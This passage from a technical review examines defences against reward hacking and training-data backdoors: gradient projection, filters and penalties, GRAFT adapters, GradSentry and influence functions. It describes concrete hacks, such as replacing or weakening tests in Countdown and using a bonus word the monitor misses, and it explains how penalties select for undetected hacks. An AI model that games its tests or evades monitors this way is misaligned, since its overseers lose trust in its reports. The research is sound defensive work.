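Another option is to keep a direction from before the model went wrong. Deng and colleagues do this in trusted-direction projection, which restricts updates to clean directions. They first measured how much the main direction of change turned during reinforcement learning. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the weights at steps 20 and 80, then found the largest direction of change at both steps using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by size.

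In a clean run, the directions at the two steps had an average cosine of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In a run that learned to exploit a loophole, the average was about 0.6, or about 53 degrees, and in some layers the cosine was below 0.1.

Even clean training changed direction noticeably within 60 steps. These are directions of accumulated weight change, so they give only a rough idea of how fast a reference gradient would drift. The hacking run had learned the exploit by about step 50, so its larger turn at step 80 may be a result of hacking rather than an early warning of it.

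To limit the turn, the method projects each gradient onto the K largest directions from clean training. Let the columns of U be these directions, σ_i their sizes, and G the reinforcement learning gradient for one weight matrix. The projected gradient is:

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G, where Λ is diagonal and Λ_ii = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

Uᵀ G measures the gradient along each clean direction, Λ gives more weight to the larger directions, and U converts the result back to the original coordinates. For example, if two clean directions lie along the first two axes and have sizes 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so a gradient column of (4, 4, 4) becomes (3, 1, 0).

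The table compares the method's true reward with that of standard training and two other methods. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation favours parameters around which the loss is flat.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
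| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| One clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

A direction fixed before reinforcement learning can therefore remain useful for some time as a limit on updates, even if it is too outdated to score single examples accurately. The lower peak with one direction suggests that the model can learn less when fewer directions are used.

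The weights in Λ also shrink the gradient, and smaller steps alone could delay hacking. But with a single direction the weight is 1, and that version delayed hacking the longest.

Deng and colleagues present this as a preliminary study. It covers one 3-billion-parameter model and one kind of loophole. They mention positive early results from updating the trusted directions during training, but give no figures. The updates would need to come from clean data, because directions taken from the reinforcement learning run itself could include a hack the model had just learned.

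## Evasion by data suppliers and by the model in training

The sixth assumption is that the filter still works when a data supplier chooses examples to evade it, or when reinforcement learning keeps rewarding the hacks it misses.

### How undetected hacks take over

Suppose that 89 percent of a model's rollouts are honest, 10 percent contain a hack that the filter detects, and 1 percent contain a hack that it misses. In each round of training, hacks that stay in the update double in frequency relative to honest work. Hacks that the filter drops are neither reinforced nor penalized, so their frequency relative to honest work stays the same. The table shows each type's percentage of all rollouts.

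| Rounds | Detectable hacks, no filter | Undetectable hacks, no filter | Detectable hacks, with filter | Undetectable hacks, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 81 | 8 | 6 | 39 |
| 9 | 89 | 9 | 2 | 84 |

The filter slows the spread of hacking, but after nine rounds 86 percent of rollouts are hacks. Undetectable hacks are far more common than they would be without the filter, because the detectable ones no longer compete with them. The share of rollouts that the filter flags falls from 10 to 2 percent, so a developer who watches only the flags would think hacking was disappearing.

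Making the undetectable hack rarer at the start only delays this. If it began at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, it would reach the same level about seven rounds later.

### Dropping a rollout or penalising it

Dropping detected hacks and penalising them both favour undetected hacks, but penalising does so more directly. Suppose a GRPO group contains two honest failures with a reward of 0, and one detected and one undetected hack with a reward of 1 each. The filter either drops the detected hack without recalculating the other advantages, or subtracts 2 from its reward.

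| Rollout | Advantage, no filter | Advantage, dropping | Advantage, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest failure | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Detected hack | +1 | none | −1.41 |
| Undetected hack | +1 | +1 | +1.41 |

Under the penalty, the two hacks earn different rewards only because the filter detects one of them. The update pushes the model away from the detected hack and towards the undetected one, so training directly rewards low filter scores. If the filter drops detected rollouts instead, they contribute nothing to the update, and the model never gets a lower reward for being detected. The undetected hack still becomes more common, but only because training reinforces it and not the other.

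A penalty is most useful when a detector's errors are random, because no kind of hack then reliably escapes detection. This may help explain why penalties suppressed hacking better than screening in the intervention benchmark when the monitor's labels were randomly flipped. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because the model can learn to use the kinds of hacks that the detector misses.

### Confining hacks to removable parameters

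*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tests penalties and filtering when the monitor has consistent blind spots, and proposes an alternative called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small groups of neurons to each layer, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active while the model generates rollouts.

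Rollouts that the monitor does not flag update both adapters, while flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient. The doubling keeps the total reinforcement of flagged hacks about the same, because weaker reinforcement would favour undetected hacks. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter, ideally removing the hacking with it. Some training steps use the retain adapter alone, usually in a separate "anchor" environment without loopholes, so that the model still works well without the forget adapter.

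In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3 8B played Countdown, a game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution along with the function that tests it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that accepts anything, by deleting the check that each number appears exactly once, or by substituting an easier problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7 percent of rollouts. The monitor flagged every replaced test but none of the other hacks.

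Without intervention, the model learned to replace the test in most rollouts. A penalty eliminated that hack, but the model deleted the check in about 26 percent of rollouts instead, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the reward and the flagged hacks would have chosen a penalised model from among those trained without GRAFT.

During GRAFT training, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of rollouts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6 percent. On a version of the game without loopholes, the resulting model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original. The extra adapter alone does not explain the result, because when every rollout updated both adapters, the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time after the deletion.

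The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which tells or permits the model to hack during training and removes that instruction afterwards. It left more hacking than GRAFT and gave worse results on the game, but it did as well as GRAFT when only half of the prompts allowed hacks.

### The comparison with filtering

The Countdown experiment did not include a filter that drops flagged rollouts. The researchers tested such a filter in six simpler environments, using a model with 135 million parameters. The tasks were repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting a list, and answering three kinds of simple question. In one environment, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and could earn a small bonus by adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected all but "indeed", and a model trained with penalties learned to use "indeed" consistently.

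Across the six environments, filtering and penalties both nearly eliminated detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method and still improved on the original model's performance, though often by less than penalties did. Models trained with GRAFT also hacked less than penalised models when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could normally detect.

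GRAFT still used some penalties in this comparison. In each step, 128 of the 640 rollouts came from the retain adapter alone, and the algorithm penalised any of these that the monitor flagged. The result also depended on which hacks the monitor could detect. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words in the addition task, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60 percent of the time.

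The last experiment used supervised fine-tuning, where the data is fixed and hacks cannot spread from one round to the next. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on records of programming work, half of which contained reward hacks, but labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt to cheat.

With that prompt, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the 99 tasks. The untrained model hacked on about 30 percent, and so did a model trained on data with every hack removed. Even a perfect filter can only stop a model from learning new hacking, not remove existing tendencies. Without the prompt, most methods kept the hacking rate below about 5 percent, but dropping only the labelled hacks did not. These results come from a single training run per method, and the GRAFT model's true rate with the prompt could be as high as about 3 percent.

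### What carries over to a gradient filter

The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules that checked a rollout's text. The argument about selection also applies to gradient filters, because it requires only that some rewarded hacks consistently escape detection and that the model can learn to produce them.

The hacking rates do not apply to a gradient filter, because they depend on which hacks the detector misses. A model can easily switch from "actually" to "indeed", and the researchers deliberately chose environments in which penalties led to undetected hacking. If different hacks share a gradient direction, a gradient filter could detect hacks that a word-based rule would miss, leaving the model fewer ways to evade detection. But the filter could also stop detecting a hack, because the hack's gradient shrinks as the model learns to produce it.

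GRAFT may work partly because detected hacks keep their reward during training, so training puts less pressure on the model to find undetected ones, as in the columns without a filter in the first table. In Countdown, the undetectable hacks never became more common than they were at the start. This doesn't explain every experiment, since the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training in some of the simpler environments. The forget adapter may also learn something common to all the hacks, so that the undetected ones change the retain adapter less.

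A developer could combine the two approaches by using gradient scores to decide which rollouts update only the forget adapter. A false positive would then do about as much harm as dropping a good rollout, because deleting the adapter would remove what the model learned from that rollout. The combination would still fail if the model hacked in every rollout. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model stopped producing honest answers, so the retain adapter had nothing good to learn from.

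### Data chosen to pass a screen

A supplier can look for weaknesses in a filter before training begins. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one dataset and create a backdoor in another.

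The main experiments by Clarke and colleagues measured what models learned and did not test a gradient filter. Their result is still a warning for any filter that scores examples in isolation, because an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. An online filter partly accounts for this, since the current model's gradients reflect what it has learned from earlier examples, but it still scores each example separately.

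### The shape of a single gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoor examples without a reference direction. It measures how each example's gradient is spread over different directions within one weight matrix, the output layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score for each possible next token.

Singular value decomposition gives each direction a size σ_i. GradSentry takes the 16 largest sizes, divides each by their total to get a share p_i, and calculates the normalised spectral entropy:

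H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i / log 16

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if its size is equal in all 16 directions. With only three directions, the divisor becomes log 3, so sizes of 8, 1 and 1 give about 0.58, while sizes of 4, 3 and 3 give about 0.99. Zhao and colleagues expect backdoor examples to score higher because these examples teach the model both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output.

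GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the low-scoring and high-scoring peaks. If there are no clear peaks, it uses 0.7. It doesn't need to group the examples into clusters.

The main tests used Llama 2 7B and four question-and-answer datasets, with backdoors in 10 percent of the examples. The triggers ranged from rare words to a biblical writing style, and every attack aimed to make the model add an invitation to click a malicious link. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50 and 99.5 percent of the time. GradSentry found every backdoor example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the success rate fell to zero.

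GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients, missed about 11 percent of the backdoor examples in the WebQA dataset, yet the attacks still failed completely, so finding every example may not have been necessary. GradSentry's precision on WebQA was only 54 to 58 percent, meaning that 42 to 46 percent of the examples it removed were clean. It made very few mistakes on the other three datasets.

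GradSentry has a clearer advantage when backdoor examples are very rare or very common. It found all of them at every proportion from 1 to 90 percent. When backdoor examples made up more than half of the data, its average F1 was 98.8 percent, while the two clustering methods scored 50 percent or less. GRIFT's clustering had a similar weakness when most examples were hacks.

Zhao and colleagues also report how much data the filters remove from a completely clean dataset. The table gives the percentage of examples each method kept. CUBE clusters the model's internal representations.

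| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79.5 | 52.5 | 89.4 |
| FreebaseQA | 66.2 | 95.7 | 99.9 |
| CoQA | 56.8 | 77.6 | 99.9 |
| NQ | 91.2 | 91.7 | 99.4 |

GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds to score each example, which could be fast enough for use during training. It also found every backdoor example in data that the researchers had designed to evade it.

### Could GradSentry be measuring length?

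The output layer's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, so it can't have more nonzero directions than the loss has tokens. Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the gradient for a four-token answer has at most four nonzero directions, and its entropy can't exceed log 4 / log 16 = 0.5. An answer needs at least eight tokens to reach 0.75, which is close to the best threshold on three of the four datasets.

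Answers to factual questions are often only a few words long, and the attacker's output adds a whole clause. Much of GradSentry's success could therefore come from detecting longer answers. Comparing it with a filter that only counts tokens would help settle this. A length detector would be of little use against a reward hack or bad advice that is as long as the honest alternative.

The filter's performance also depends on which layer the gradients come from. On one dataset, gradients from the output layer gave an F1 of 99.8 percent. Gradients from LoRA adapters, which take less computation, gave at most 27 percent with the automatic threshold and at most 67 percent with the best possible one.

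### Influence after a change of meaning

Attempts to trace backdoors with influence functions have had mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* found that the method worked well with one type of trigger but was much less accurate with several types. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* reports that even an advanced approximation of the inverse Hessian failed to reliably trace a poisoned output to the data responsible.

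A more recent approach compares the influence of training examples before and after a change to the test cases. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) reverses the meaning of the test cases, for instance by adding "not". A normal review that helps a model recognise praise should have the opposite influence once the praise in the test case becomes criticism. A backdoor example works through its trigger, so its influence should stay strong and keep the same sign. *Delta-Influence* (Li et al.) applies a related test to image models and looks for training examples whose influence falls sharply when a transformation breaks their link to the affected output.

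One change of meaning was not enough to isolate the poisoned examples. In a test on the language model T5-small, Li flagged 653 examples, of which only 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5 percent. Li also used the test texts with the most trigger words, which a developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't have selected.

Li then used six changes, covering wording, meaning and sentence structure. The new test had 1,000 film-review examples, 3.3 percent of them poisoned. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most between changes found all the poisoned ones, with a precision of 66 percent. Flagging only those that looked suspicious under several kinds of change found 91 percent of the poisoned examples, with a precision of 100 percent. When Li set the thresholds on two kinds of change and tested them on the third, the average F1 was 86 percent.

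These results are promising, but the explanation is unsettled. The original idea was that poisoned examples keep the same influence, while one of the improved methods looks for influence that varies unusually. The method is also slow, taking up to four hours on one A100 to score 1,000 examples, or about 14 seconds each, for a much smaller model than the one in the GradSentry tests.

Li also poisoned 1 percent of a grade-school maths dataset and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it. Only 15 of the 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but removing all 100 and retraining eliminated the attacker's output without reducing accuracy. If Li used the full training set of about 7,500 problems, about 60 poisoned examples remained. Either the removed examples had caused most of the damage or this run was unusually favourable, so the experiment needs repeating with other random seeds and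 a control that removes 100 random examples.

### A fair test of robustness

A test should hold out whole kinds of hack, not just new examples of the kinds in the reference set. In Countdown, for example, developers could build the reference direction from replaced tests alone, run the gradient filter throughout reinforcement learning, and measure how often the model deletes the check or substitutes an easier problem. Repeating this with each hack as the known one would show whether the result depends on which hack was chosen. The test should compare dropping, penalties, GRAFT, and random removal of the same number of rollouts.

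The test also needs a second detector that isn't used in training, such as a hidden set of correct tests or people reading a sample of rollouts. If the filter flags fewer rollouts while the second detector finds as many hacks as before, the model has shifted to hacks that the filter misses. Developers shouldn't use the second detector to choose a threshold or checkpoint, because that would select for models that evade it too.

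Finally, developers should test the trained model on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data, where a backdoor may be more likely to appear. The tests should cover harmful advice and other broad effects as well as the original hack. Developers also need to run many tests, because even if 300 independent tests find no hacks, the true rate could still plausibly be up to about 1 percent, the starting rate of the undetectable hack in the first table.
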